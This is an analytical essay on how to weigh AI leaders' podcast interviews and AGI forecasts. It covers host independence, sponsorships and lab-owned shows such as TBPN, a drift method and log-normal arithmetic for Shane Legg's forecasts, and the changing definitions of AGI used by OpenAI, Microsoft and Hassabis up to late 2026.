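Critics of Fridman's style have mostly focused on his interviews with politicians. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Idiot* (2025), a profile of Fridman named after the Dostoyevsky novel, describes him staying silent while Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu defended settlements in the West Bank. Siobhan McHugh, a podcast scholar, told the magazine that the show was "glorified PR". She said Fridman lets guests present the sides of themselves they like, which attracts famous guests, who bring in more listeners. The profile adds that leaders who can reach a larger audience this way have less reason to face reporters.

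Fridman declined to speak to the magazine, but he had answered this kind of criticism after interviewing Ukraine's president. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Volodymyr Zelenskyy*, he says he asks challenging questions, including follow-ups, "but always with empathy", because he wants the guest to open up. He trusts listeners to notice when a guest is not being honest, and thinks grilling people often reveals little and mainly pleases those who already hate them. Bhaskar Sunkara, president of The Nation and a former guest, also defended the style to Columbia Journalism Review, saying that long, open conversation can reveal a lot about a person's worldview.

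The defense that listeners can judge for themselves works better for character than for technical claims. Listeners can tell whether Altman sounds evasive, but not whether OpenAI's alignment work is keeping up with its models' capabilities, because the evidence is inside the company. A follow-up question is one of the few ways to get any of that evidence on record.

Fridman is not always soft on lab leaders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Lex Fridman's Second Podcast* (2024) that Fridman asked Altman harder questions than expected that year and got many answers that Mowshowitz believed were genuine. A host who presses too hard may lose future guests, and Mowshowitz described the job as getting "the best interviews you can while still getting interviews".

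### Who gets invited, and on what terms

Patel said in *AMA*, a question-and-answer episode recorded for the launch of his book, that influential people often ask to come on his show and that he usually turns them down. His main test is whether he wants to spend one to two weeks reading everything the person has written and talking to others about their work. He also said that big names matter little to the show's growth. His most popular guest by far was Sarah Payne, a scholar little known to the public, and the lab chiefs ranked far down the list.

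If famous guests do not bring the most listeners, Patel depends less on the lab leaders' goodwill than an outsider might assume. But when his friends asked when he realized the podcast could support him, he said it was while selling advertisements for an episode with Zuckerberg, so at least one famous guest helped turn the show into a business.

The friends asking the questions were Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, both researchers at Anthropic. Patel told them that the podcast's output came from them and a couple of other people "feeding me ideas" in a group chat and in person. He was probably exaggerating to be kind. Advice like this helps explain why his technical questions are so good, but it could lead him to share assumptions common at Anthropic. A historian should remember the friendship when reading his interviews with Amodei, who runs the company.

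Fridman's access to technology leaders began with Musk. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Fridman was the lead author of a disputed 2019 MIT study claiming that drivers using Tesla's Autopilot did not become distracted. The study caught the attention of Musk, who runs Tesla, and he invited Fridman to the company's headquarters for an interview. The show's audience then grew from thousands to millions, and other technology leaders also gave Fridman interviews.

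Listeners rarely learn whether a guest saw the questions in advance or could ask for cuts. Branwen published the terms of his interview, but for the lab leaders, the best evidence is what happens on the recording. Patel raised rumors about new Google DeepMind models with Legg but told him he did not have to comment. Fridman said he would try to "trick" Hassabis into saying when Google's Gemini 3 model would come out, but Hassabis gave no date and instead explained how the company numbers its versions. Refusals like these at least show that the host was free to ask. When a subject never comes up, a listener cannot tell whether the guest had ruled it out or the host had forgotten it.

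### Sponsors

Google advertises on the Dwarkesh Podcast, and its own AI chiefs have been guests on the show. Its Gemini 3 model was the first of three sponsors listed for the November 2025 interview with Sutskever, whose company, Safe Superintelligence, competes with Google. The podcast has also carried an advertisement for Google's programming tool Gemini CLI and, later, one for its video model Gemini Omni.

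In the interview, Sutskever said that Gemini's developers appeared to have found a way to get more out of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. There is little reason to think he said this as a favor to the sponsor, because he brought it up himself, said he was going by what people wrote on Twitter, and went on to argue that pre-training would eventually run out of data.

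The advertisement is a more doubtful source for Patel's own opinions because Google paid for it, though it may be sincere. Writing in the first person, he says that Gemini 3 is the first model he has used "that can find connections I haven't anticipated". Patel had long complained that language models know a lot but fail to connect facts from different fields. He once raised this with Amodei, and in *AMA* he said he knew of no case in which a model had made a discovery that way. Someone tracing how Patel's view changed could easily take the advertisement as evidence.

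Fridman also endorses his sponsors personally, but none of those that Columbia Journalism Review lists is a frontier lab. Most are consumer brands or business software, such as the drink Athletic Greens and the online store platform Shopify.

### Shows that the labs own

Some labs make their own podcasts. OpenAI describes the OpenAI Podcast as "told by the people closest to the work". In the first episode, released on June 18, 2025, Altman talked to the host, Andrew Mayne, for 40 minutes about AGI and GPT-5. The mathematician Hannah Fry, an outside academic, hosts Google DeepMind's podcast. She interviewed Legg in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), so readers can compare how the lab's host and an independent host questioned him.

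Fry tells listeners at the start that Legg was "remarkably candid". The interview is at least as informative as Patel's on the meaning of AGI. Fry read out several rival definitions and had Legg respond to each. When asked whether the term was still useful, Legg said that perhaps it had been a mistake not to define it early on. A question about risk was much easier to answer. Fry gave the example of an AI that becomes good at chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethics, and asked how important it was to study such things in advance. Legg said it was very important. A guest could hardly say anything else, so the answer is weak evidence of how he ranks safety against his other aims.

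In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a show that streams three hours of technology and business talk each weekday. Its guests had included Altman, Zuckerberg and Nadella. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, told staff in *OpenAI acquires TBPN* (2026) that the show was one of the places where the day-to-day conversation about AI was happening. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reported that Simo had promised TBPN would keep its editorial independence and choose its own guests. Altman wrote that he did not expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI.

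TBPN, the tech talk show OpenAI bought, reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026). TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media* adds that TBPN's staff will also help with OpenAI's communications and marketing, and that the show is winding down its advertising business. Net Influencer's *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN to expand AI communications strategy* (2026) reported that this business was on track to bring in more than $30 million in 2026. Google's Gemini had been one of the sponsors. Ending the advertising will free the hosts from advertisers but leave them dependent on OpenAI.

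Historians who cite Sam Altman's interviews on TBPN should check the date of the episode. The hosts owned the show until April 2, 2026, and have since been employees of OpenAI, which Altman runs.

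## How to compare forecasts made years apart

Shane Legg is known for forecasting AGI for 2028 and sticking to it. That year appears in his blog posts from 2009 and 2011 and in his interviews from 2023 and 2025, but in the blog posts it was an average, and in the interviews it was the year by which he gave AGI even odds. The passing of more than a decade without AGI should also have affected the odds. A historian needs some arithmetic to tell whether he changed his mind, and the same arithmetic works for the other speakers.

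### Implied dates and drift

A historian should write down five things about each forecast:

- the date on which the speaker made it
- the threshold, meaning the exact capability it is about
- the probability, if the speaker gave one
- the horizon, such as "by 2028" or "in five years"
- any conditions, such as Legg's in 2011 that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war"

A forecast's implied date is the date of the statement plus the horizon. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported in 2026 that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, which implies 2028 or 2029. No calculation is needed when speakers name a calendar year, but they often don't say whether they mean the start or the end of it. When Legg said 2028, he evidently meant by the end of the year, because he joked on the Dwarkesh Podcast that someone would tell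 him in 2029 that he had been wrong.

Two forecasts by the same person give a rate of change, or drift:

drift = (later implied date − earlier implied date) / (years between the statements)

A drift of zero means the speaker has kept to a fixed date, and a drift of one means the speaker always puts AGI the same number of years away. Someone who says "ten years" in 2015 and again in 2025 has moved the implied date from 2025 to 2035, a drift of one. A negative drift means the implied date has moved earlier. Someone who says "ten years" in 2020 and "four years" in 2024 has moved it from 2030 to 2028, a drift of −0.5.

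Drift is unreliable over short gaps because people round. If a speaker rounds each horizon to the nearest year, the change in the implied date can be wrong by up to a year. This makes the drift wrong by up to 0.5 for statements two years apart, but by less than 0.1 for statements twelve years apart.

The forecasts must also be compared at the same probability. In early 2026, Amodei gave a 90% chance within ten years, or by 2036. Legg gave even odds by 2028. The gap between those dates doesn't show how much the two disagree, because Amodei's date for even odds would be much earlier than 2036.

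### Why the thresholds have to match

*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to score AGI 2027 predictions, compared three forecasts published in 2026.

| Forecaster | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | AGI, with no definition | 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | An automated coder, able to replace people in an AI lab's programming | 2028 |
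| LEAP, a panel of experts and forecasters | AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050 (median) |

The earliest and latest predicted dates in the table are 23 years apart. This is partly because the forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and partly because they are predicting different milestones. The table can't show how much of the gap comes from each cause.

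Forecasts are hard to compare when a speaker changes thresholds between interviews. Suppose someone gives a date for threshold A and, years later, a date for a harder threshold B. The difference between the two dates combines the speaker's change of mind about A with the time they expect to pass between A and B. A historian can separate the two only if the speaker gave dates for both thresholds on the same occasion.

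Legg defined two levels of AGI in December 2025, when Hannah Fry interviewed him for Google DeepMind's podcast. He used "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do, and "full AGI" for one that can do everything human minds can, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. He gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it, so between 2031 and 2034.

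That range isn't comparable with his 2023 forecast of AGI by 2028, because what he called AGI in 2023 is almost exactly what he called minimal AGI in 2025. He defined the two in nearly the same words and proposed nearly the same test, a broad set of tasks with known human scores followed by a deliberate search for something people can do and the machine can't. In 2025 he added that the searchers should get a month or two and be allowed to look inside the system. His drift between the two interviews was therefore zero. Comparing the 2028 date with the range would wrongly suggest that his forecast had slipped by three to six years in just over two, a drift of between 1.4 and 2.8, which is worse than "always N years away".

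His earlier threshold was looser. In the blog posts he wrote of "human level" or "roughly human level" AGI, and in a 2011 email interview he called "human level" "a rather vague term". Anyone comparing his later forecasts with those from that period has to assume that he had much the same thing in mind.

Readers can also attach other people's definitions to Legg's date. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of Legg's September 2026 interview with the Financial Times, says that DeepMind defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, which is close to Legg's full AGI. The same article gives his even odds by 2028, but those are for minimal AGI, and a hurried reader could easily apply them to DeepMind's definition. The year 2028 alone doesn't identify his AGI forecast either, because TIME reported in 2023 that he saw a 70% chance of solving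 alignment by 2028.

### What Legg predicted in 2009 and 2011

In a blog post at the end of 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He would therefore have started making this forecast in about 1999, some two years before the date he later gave Patel. In 2009 he tried to be more systematic and worked out a probability distribution. The most likely year (the mode) was about 2025, but the mean was 2028 because the chance he gave to the 2030s pulled it up. He put 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036.

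Legg's 2009 blog post mentions 2028 but doesn't give it as his median, the year by which he thought AGI was as likely as not. Later accounts do. Fortune (2025) wrote that Legg had said for decades that his "median forecast" was 2028. Legg confirmed to Fry that he was still at 50-50 by 2028, then said that people could see this on his blog from 2009.

*Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) reported Legg's range correctly but put 2025 in the headline. A historian with only that headline and the Fortune article would think Legg's date had moved by three years between 2009 and 2025, a drift of about 0.2 years per year, although the two articles only summarized the same forecast differently.

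Legg's post of December 31, 2011, makes it possible to work out the median. He wrote that he was leaving his prediction unchanged, and described it as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The wait can't be negative, and the curve has a long tail of late dates. Two numbers fix its shape, μ and the variance σ²:

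mode = e^(μ − σ²)

median = e^μ

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Counting years from 2011, the mean is 17 and the mode is 14. Dividing the mean by the mode removes μ and leaves e^(3σ²/2), so

σ² = (2/3) ln(17/14) ≈ 0.13

The median is then 17 × e^(−σ²/2), or about 15.9 years after 2011, which is close to 2027. Legg's own 2011 figures therefore imply about a 57% chance of AGI by 2028.

A log-normal curve also fits the 2009 post. With that mean and mode, the shortest interval containing 90% of the probability runs from about 2018 to 2038, close to the 2018 to 2036 that Legg published. He probably used a log-normal curve, or something very like it, from the start.

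### Whether the forecast stayed the same

By 2023 twelve of the seventeen years had passed, and Legg did not think AGI had arrived. On his 2011 curve there had been about a 22% chance that it would have. Those early dates were now impossible, so the remaining probability has to be scaled up to make 100% again:

(0.571 − 0.215) / (1 − 0.215) ≈ 0.45

Once 2023 has passed without AGI, the 2011 forecast's chance of AGI by 2028 falls from 57% to about 45%, and its median moves from about 2027 to about 2028.6. This drop follows from the original forecast and doesn't mean the forecaster has become more pessimistic. The 57% already combined a 22% chance that AGI would arrive by 2023 with a 78% chance that it wouldn't, in which case the chance by 2028 would be 45%. A 2021 report from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, takes the same step, treating the years without AGI so far as evidence about how soon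 it will come.

The 50% chance of AGI by 2028 that Legg gave Patel in 2023 was about five points higher than his old curve implied. This calculation assumes that his threshold hadn't changed and that the absence of AGI was the only news in twelve years. It also treats dates as whole years. A more careful version starts at the end of 2011, takes "2028" in the old post to mean the middle of that year, and takes the 2023 forecast to run through the end of 2028. The result is between 48% and 49%, which is effectively the same as 50% for an estimate spoken in an interview.

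The blog alone doesn't settle the matter for 2023, because Legg also made a forecast in the 2011 email interview. He gave 2018, 2028 and 2050 as the years by which he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, assuming that no catastrophe stopped progress. That makes his median 2028, so Fortune was right about the number, if not about "decades". His uncertainty was much wider in the interview than on the blog, where the curve reaches 90% in about 2036, fourteen years earlier.

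The width matters because a wide curve puts more of its probability in the early years, and Legg's forecast lost that probability as those years passed without AGI. A log-normal curve fitted to the three interview dates gives only a 28% chance of AGI by 2028 once 2023 has arrived without it, and the median moves to about 2033. By that curve, Legg had moved his forecast much earlier when he gave 50% in 2023.

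In September 2026, TVBS's *DeepMind共同創辦人警告AI發展不能超越安全 籲審慎看待AGI*, another summary of the Financial Times interview, reported that he still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028.

| When | Chance by 2028 that Legg stated | From the 2011 blog curve | From the 2011 email answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 50% (by email) | 57% | 50% |
| October 2023 | 50% | 45% | 28% |
| December 2025 | 50% | 33% | 19% |
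| September 2026 | 50% | 24% | 13% |

The two right-hand columns show what Legg would have said if he had learned nothing since 2011 except that AGI had not arrived. Both use whole years, and the more careful dating adds at most about four points to any figure.

Legg's date is unchanged, and his drift is zero measured from the median he gave by email, or about 0.1 measured from the blog curve's median. But keeping the same date implies a big change in his view of how fast AGI is approaching. Assuming a constant chance each year, even odds by the end of 2028 required about a one in eight chance per year in October 2023 and about one in four in September 2026. Either he has seen progress that justified the higher rate, or he has repeated a well-known number without working it out again.

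Some evidence supports the first explanation. In 2023 he told Patel that he saw no big blockers, and that labs could now train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, which he had long regarded as the first step toward AGI. In 2025, well before Fry brought up his old prediction, he said minimal AGI could be one year away or five and guessed "probably about two or so", which would be around the end of 2027. A new guess so close to the old date suggests that he still believes it, though after saying 2028 for over a decade he may also find it hard to guess anything else.

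All of this assumes Legg is right that AGI hasn't arrived. According to 凤凰网科技, by September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had declared that the AGI era had begun, following the release of the company's GPT-6 Astra model, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, had also said that AGI had arrived. Legg replied that he thought the model did not meet even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which is about doing most economically valuable cognitive work. In his 2009 post he had predicted that sceptics would deny AGI when it came. A historian scoring Legg's forecast should still use his threshold for AGI, not Brockman's, because he made the forecast.

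### Comparing many forecasters at once

*How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, charts forecasts made between 2023 and April 2026 by thirteen people, FutureSearch itself, and the users of Metaculus, a prediction website. It includes only forecasters who had published at least two precise forecasts with confidence intervals, using similar definitions of AGI. The common threshold is that AI can do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people, though FutureSearch admits that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the forecasters.

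Between 2023 and 2025 most of the group moved their dates earlier, though there were exceptions, including the economist Tamay Besiroglu. During 2025 several moved their dates later, including Kokotajlo, Amodei and the Metaculus users, and only the writer Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved the date earlier, including FutureSearch, which attributed the change to rapid progress at Anthropic.

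Drift measured from start to finish misses these reversals. Someone whose forecast moved a year later in 2025 and a year earlier in 2026 would have a drift of zero, the same as someone whose forecast never changed. It is better to calculate drift between consecutive statements. The chart is too coarse for that because it rounds when each forecast was made to one of four points in time, so a forecast from January 2026 can appear under "late 2025".

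The agreement in early 2026 is also weaker evidence than it looks. The forecasters aren't independent, since they read the same news and one another's work, and "everyone who revised" excludes anyone who saw no reason to revise. FutureSearch chose the people it thinks have the best track records, so the chart shows how careful forecasters behaved, not what the AI industry thought.

Drift also doesn't show who was right. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Mostly, only the company leaders had been too optimistic, and only a little. Todd wrote that readers would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised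 in six months would take six to 18 months. Todd's own figures for the end of 2026 were too low, even though he was the only forecaster on FutureSearch's chart whose forecast had moved earlier during 2025.

Amodei and Hassabis are both on that chart, but they are unusual. FutureSearch says that most conventionally famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and that those who do generally don't update them. For many of the lab leaders' statements, a historian filling in the five items will find a year with no probability, or a confident tone with no year. Leaving the missing items blank is better than guessing, because a guessed probability or threshold can make a speaker's forecast appear to drift when it didn't.

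## What speakers mean by artificial general intelligence

A historian comparing two forecasts of AGI has to know what each speaker would count as AGI. This is difficult with OpenAI's leaders, who have used the term in a charter, a contract, podcast interviews and a product launch, rarely with exactly the same meaning. Hassabis has a more demanding definition, but reporters disagree about the test he proposed for it.

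### From the Charter to the Fridman interviews

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found that this wording had not changed since at least March 2019. Under this definition, a system qualifies by its results, regardless of how it thinks. OpenAI did not say whether "most" meant most jobs, most hours or most wages, or whether manual labor counted. These gaps mattered little in 2018, because no AI was close to meeting the definition by any of those measures.

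In March 2023, Fridman asked Altman whether large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, were the way to build AGI. Altman did not use the Charter's definition in his answer. He thought the models were part of what was needed, and that AGI would not need a body. He then said that a system unable to add significantly to scientific knowledge "is not a super intelligence". Fridman had not asked about superintelligence, which usually means AI far beyond the best humans, and soon afterwards Altman imagined that a future GPT-10 might turn out to be "a true AGI". He seems to have used the two terms loosely, so scientific discovery may not have been his threshold for AGI in 2023.

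Altman was more careful a year later. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, from March 2024, he called the question of when AGI would arrive "very poorly formed" because people define AGI differently. He preferred to ask when a system would be able to do "capability X or Y or Z". Fridman suggested that many experts of the 1990s would have called ChatGPT AGI. Altman replied that ChatGPT had not changed the world, and that to him AGI implied a major transition, though not one on the scale of a "singularity". He asked whether the global economy felt materially different since GPT-4's launch, and expected Fridman to say no.

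Fridman then asked Altman what an AGI would have to do to impress him. Altman said it would have to significantly increase the rate of scientific discovery, though he did not know if this was the right definition. In 2023 he had linked a weaker form of this ability to superintelligence, and now he used the stronger form as his personal sign of AGI. He still expected little from the first AGI in fundamental physics, and doubted that it could even determine whether a theory of everything exists.

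Unlike the Charter's definition, the economic condition depends on how people use a system as well as on what it can do. A very capable AI that few companies had adopted could meet the Charter's definition without noticeably changing the economy. Altman also told Fridman it would be depressing to have AGI and still need a human to get things done in the physical world. He evidently thought a system could be AGI without being able to do manual work, which the Charter leaves unclear.

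### The Microsoft clause

For years, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft included a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The companies therefore needed a way to decide when AGI had arrived, and Willison points out that the Charter's wording was not concrete enough for that.

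Under their 2023 agreement, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI's systems were able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total, according to documents that The Information described in December 2024. This is a test of commercial value, so a fairly ordinary product that sold well could pass it when a brilliant research system that nobody paid for would not.

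In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed, but they did not publish it.

The clause ended two months later. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models through 2032. Willison concluded from the quoted phrase that the clause was no longer in effect, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it had ended.

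While the clause was in force, OpenAI stood to gain from reaching AGI and Microsoft stood to lose. When Altman talked about AGI before April 2026, his company was a party to that contract. However, a podcast remark alone could not have triggered the clause, at least once the companies added the profit test and later the panel.

### Altman's growing impatience

By late 2024 Altman was playing down the importance of AGI as well as the usefulness of the word. In *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, Heath quoted Altman's guess that OpenAI would reach it sooner than most people thought "and it will matter much less". Less than two years earlier, OpenAI had written that AGI could "elevate humanity". In March 2024, Altman had told Fridman that AGI would have to bring a major transition in the world, and a change that mattered little would hardly meet that condition.

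In January 2025, Sam Altman told Bloomberg that AGI had "become a very sloppy term". He preferred OpenAI's scale of five levels, and said that some people would call each of the five AGI. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reported these remarks under a headline saying that OpenAI's new model had passed the AGI threshold. Fortune (2025) reported that two weeks later Altman tried to calm rumors of a secret breakthrough by writing that OpenAI was not about to deploy AGI, "nor have we built it". A historian who relied on the headline would conclude that OpenAI reached AGI about 20 months before its president said it had.

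That August he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". According to Sun (2025), in *OpenAI CEO Says ‘AGI’ Term Losing Relevance*, his reason was that rapid progress was making AGI harder to define. Others were also losing enthusiasm for the term. Fortune (2025) noted that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but by summer was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

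On the Big Technology Podcast, Altman said of AGI that "we never defined that". Windows Central reported that he also thought AGI might already have "whooshed by". OpenAI had published a definition in its Charter and agreed on another with Microsoft, but his complaint is fair if he meant that the company never produced one anyone could apply.

Altman kept using the term AGI. In the summer of 2026 he told the podcast Invest Like the Best that AGI was very near and that GPT-5.6 was close to the threshold, according to 龙's Chinese summary of the episode, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. This implies that he had some idea of where the threshold lay.

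In an August 24 interview with the podcaster David Senra, Altman made remarks that bear on his economic condition for AGI. Huxiu's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026) reports that he had expected GPT-4 to upend the software industry immediately in 2023, but that the economy's enormous inertia prevented this. People kept buying from the same companies and working in the same ways. Altman admitted that he still copied and pasted by hand and dealt with email the old way, although he had a tool that should have changed how he used a computer. If adoption is that slow, the economy could feel much the same for years after a system met every other definition of AGI.

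### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At a press briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival, according to a report in The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era."

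A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He did not say which capabilities AGI required. The headline of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) comes from his closing words.

Reporters chose remarks of different strength from the same briefing. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes Greg Brockman as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, also quotes him leaving it "up to the reader to decide for themselves". The quotations show that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but not that the company had applied a definition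 and found that Astra met it.

Two days earlier, the Sources podcast had released its first episode, in which Altman dismisses the term. The podcast is by Alex Heath, the journalist who had also written the 2024 article about lowering the bar. In Sources' *Trailer*, Heath promised the full conversation on September 1 "everywhere you can get podcasts", but the episode's page, *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, offers it in full only to paying subscribers. The Australian magazine Information Age quotes the relevant passage at some length.

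Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He said that it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that many people would look at current models and say, "Okay, it's there". When Heath asked how significant a declaration of AGI would be, Altman said it would not matter. He said people at OpenAI talked much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about whether they had reached AGI.

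Both men thought the term was vague and that current models were at or near whatever it described. They differed over whether to announce it, a smaller disagreement than the headlines suggest. Altman called AGI a marketing term, and within two days his company's president was using it to launch a product.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was sure Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticized the definitions of AGI. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the Charter's threshold could move without any change in AI. OpenAI has also defined AGI as AI systems generally smarter than humans, and Johnson asked which humans, at which tasks, and with which tools.

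### Hassabis and the Einstein test

Hassabis still uses the term "artificial general intelligence" and reserves it for systems with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He does not accept strong scores on narrow tests as a substitute. In February 2026 he said that current systems lacked consistency across domains and sometimes failed at simple math problems, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

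He also proposed what people now call the Einstein test. Developers would train an AI only on knowledge from before a certain date and see whether it could make one of Einstein's discoveries by itself. Reports differ on the date and the discovery. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, wrote that Hassabis had proposed in February a cutoff of 1901, with Einstein's 1905 papers as the target, including those on special relativity and the photoelectric effect. Kanchwala wrote that the cutoff would be 1911 and the target would be general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915.

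Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* identifies the February recording as Hassabis's interview with Varun Mayya at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore on February 17. It gives the test's cutoff as 1911, as does The Asia Business Daily, which quotes Hassabis directly. Citations of that interview should therefore use 1911 and general relativity. 程 may have confused it with another occasion, since Hassabis has varied the details. In his 2025 conversation with Fridman, he suggested a cutoff of 1900 and asking for both theories of relativity.

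The test's cutoff date changes what the AI would have to discover. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and his insight that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small region, and mathematicians had already worked out the geometry of curved spaces. An AI trained up to that year would start with much of the material and have to find the equations that connect matter to the curvature of space and time. One trained only up to 1901 would have none of Einstein's work and would have to make several breakthroughs in different parts of physics. Neither version is obviously harder, but a system could pass one and fail the other.

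程 also changed the test from a sufficient condition for AGI to a necessary one. Hassabis said that if a system could derive general relativity, "that would be AGI", but in 程's version only a system that passes deserves the name. Almost no human could meet that requirement. Even as a sufficient condition, the test fits awkwardly with Hassabis's own definition, because an AI could be brilliant at physics and still make childish mistakes elsewhere.

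### The definitions applied to the models of late 2026

The same models meet some of these thresholds but not others. The table also includes a standard that Altman has mentioned but not adopted as a definition. According to The Decoder, he thought "a lot of people" a decade earlier would have accepted GPT-4 or GPT-5 as AGI.

| Threshold | Who set it | Status in late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
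| Would have passed for AGI to many people a decade earlier | Altman, in passing | Met | By Altman's account, GPT-4 was already enough |
| Adds significantly to scientific knowledge | Altman in 2023, as a minimum for superintelligence | Met in mathematics | Astra has helped to solve long-standing open problems |
| Significantly raises the world's rate of scientific discovery | Altman in 2024 | Undecidable | No agreed measure of the overall rate |
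| Makes the global economy feel materially different | Altman in 2024 | Unmet in August | Altman said that the economy was adapting slowly |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's Charter | Unmet if manual labor counts, disputed if it does not | Astra works through a computer; Legg denied that it met OpenAI's definition |
| Generally smarter than humans | OpenAI | Undecidable | OpenAI does not specify the humans or the tasks |
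| Able to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 | Undecidable | Ability to earn is not the same as earnings, and nobody now has to rule on it |
| Can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can | Legg, as "minimal AGI" | Unmet, in Legg's view | In September he still gave even odds by 2028 |
| Full range of human cognitive abilities | Hassabis | Unmet, in Hassabis's view | In October he put AGI two to three years away |
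| Derives general relativity from knowledge up to 1911 | Hassabis | Undecidable for existing models | They have already read about relativity |

The evidence on mathematics comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which also reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Axios mentions an improved result on the gaps between prime numbers. These achievements meet Altman's 2023 condition in mathematics, but he presented it as necessary for superintelligence, so meeting it does not make Astra a superintelligence.

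The two "unmet" verdicts from Google DeepMind's founders are their own judgments, and independent evidence is harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare AI with people, and Brockman called the test "saturated". The foundation called Astra meaningful progress toward generalization but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Walsh explained that the test covers only one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to new problems.

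Results also depend on how testers set up the model. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that the foundation verified scores of 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup. Someone who thinks AGI should handle an unfamiliar task without special preparation will give more weight to the lower score.

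For most of the other rows, someone would have to decide what the definition means before better measurements could help. A labor economist could test the Charter's threshold fairly well after choosing a list of jobs and a way to weight them, but the answer would depend heavily on those choices.

### Whether the goalposts moved for convenience

Speakers change their use of "AGI" in three ways.

- **A new word for the same threshold.** Legg did this when he began to say "minimal AGI".
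- **A new threshold under the same word.** OpenAI and Microsoft did this when they replaced superior performance at most work with the ability to earn $100 billion.
- **Refusal of the word.** Amodei prefers "powerful AI", which he defines separately. Altman's refusals are less complete. In 2024 he rejected the question and then gave two conditions of his own, and in 2026 he rejected the term and then said that AGI was "sort of" here.

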